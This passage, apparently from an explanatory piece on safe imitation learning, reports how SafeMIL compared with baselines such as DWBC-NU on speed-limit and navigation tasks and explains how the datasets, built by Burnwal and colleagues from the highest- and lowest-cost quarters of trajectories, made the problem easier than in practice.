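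SafeMIL was safer than all the imitation baselines, including DWBC-NU, on three tasks with a speed limit. It did best on one of three navigation tasks and was competitive on the other two. Larger groups made the policy safer up to a point. The comparison doesn't show whether DWBC-NU did worse because of its assumed share, its missing floor or something else.

The datasets also made the problem easier than it would be in practice. Burnwal and colleagues built them using hidden rewards and costs. They took unsafe trajectories from the quarter with the highest cost and safe ones from the quarter with the lowest, so the pool had no borderline cases. They also kept only trajectories with fairly high rewards, so the safe ones were also competent. An ordinary pool could include trajectories in which the robot stands still and so never breaks the speed limit. A scorer trained with speeding as the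 only bad behaviour would have no basis for rejecting them.
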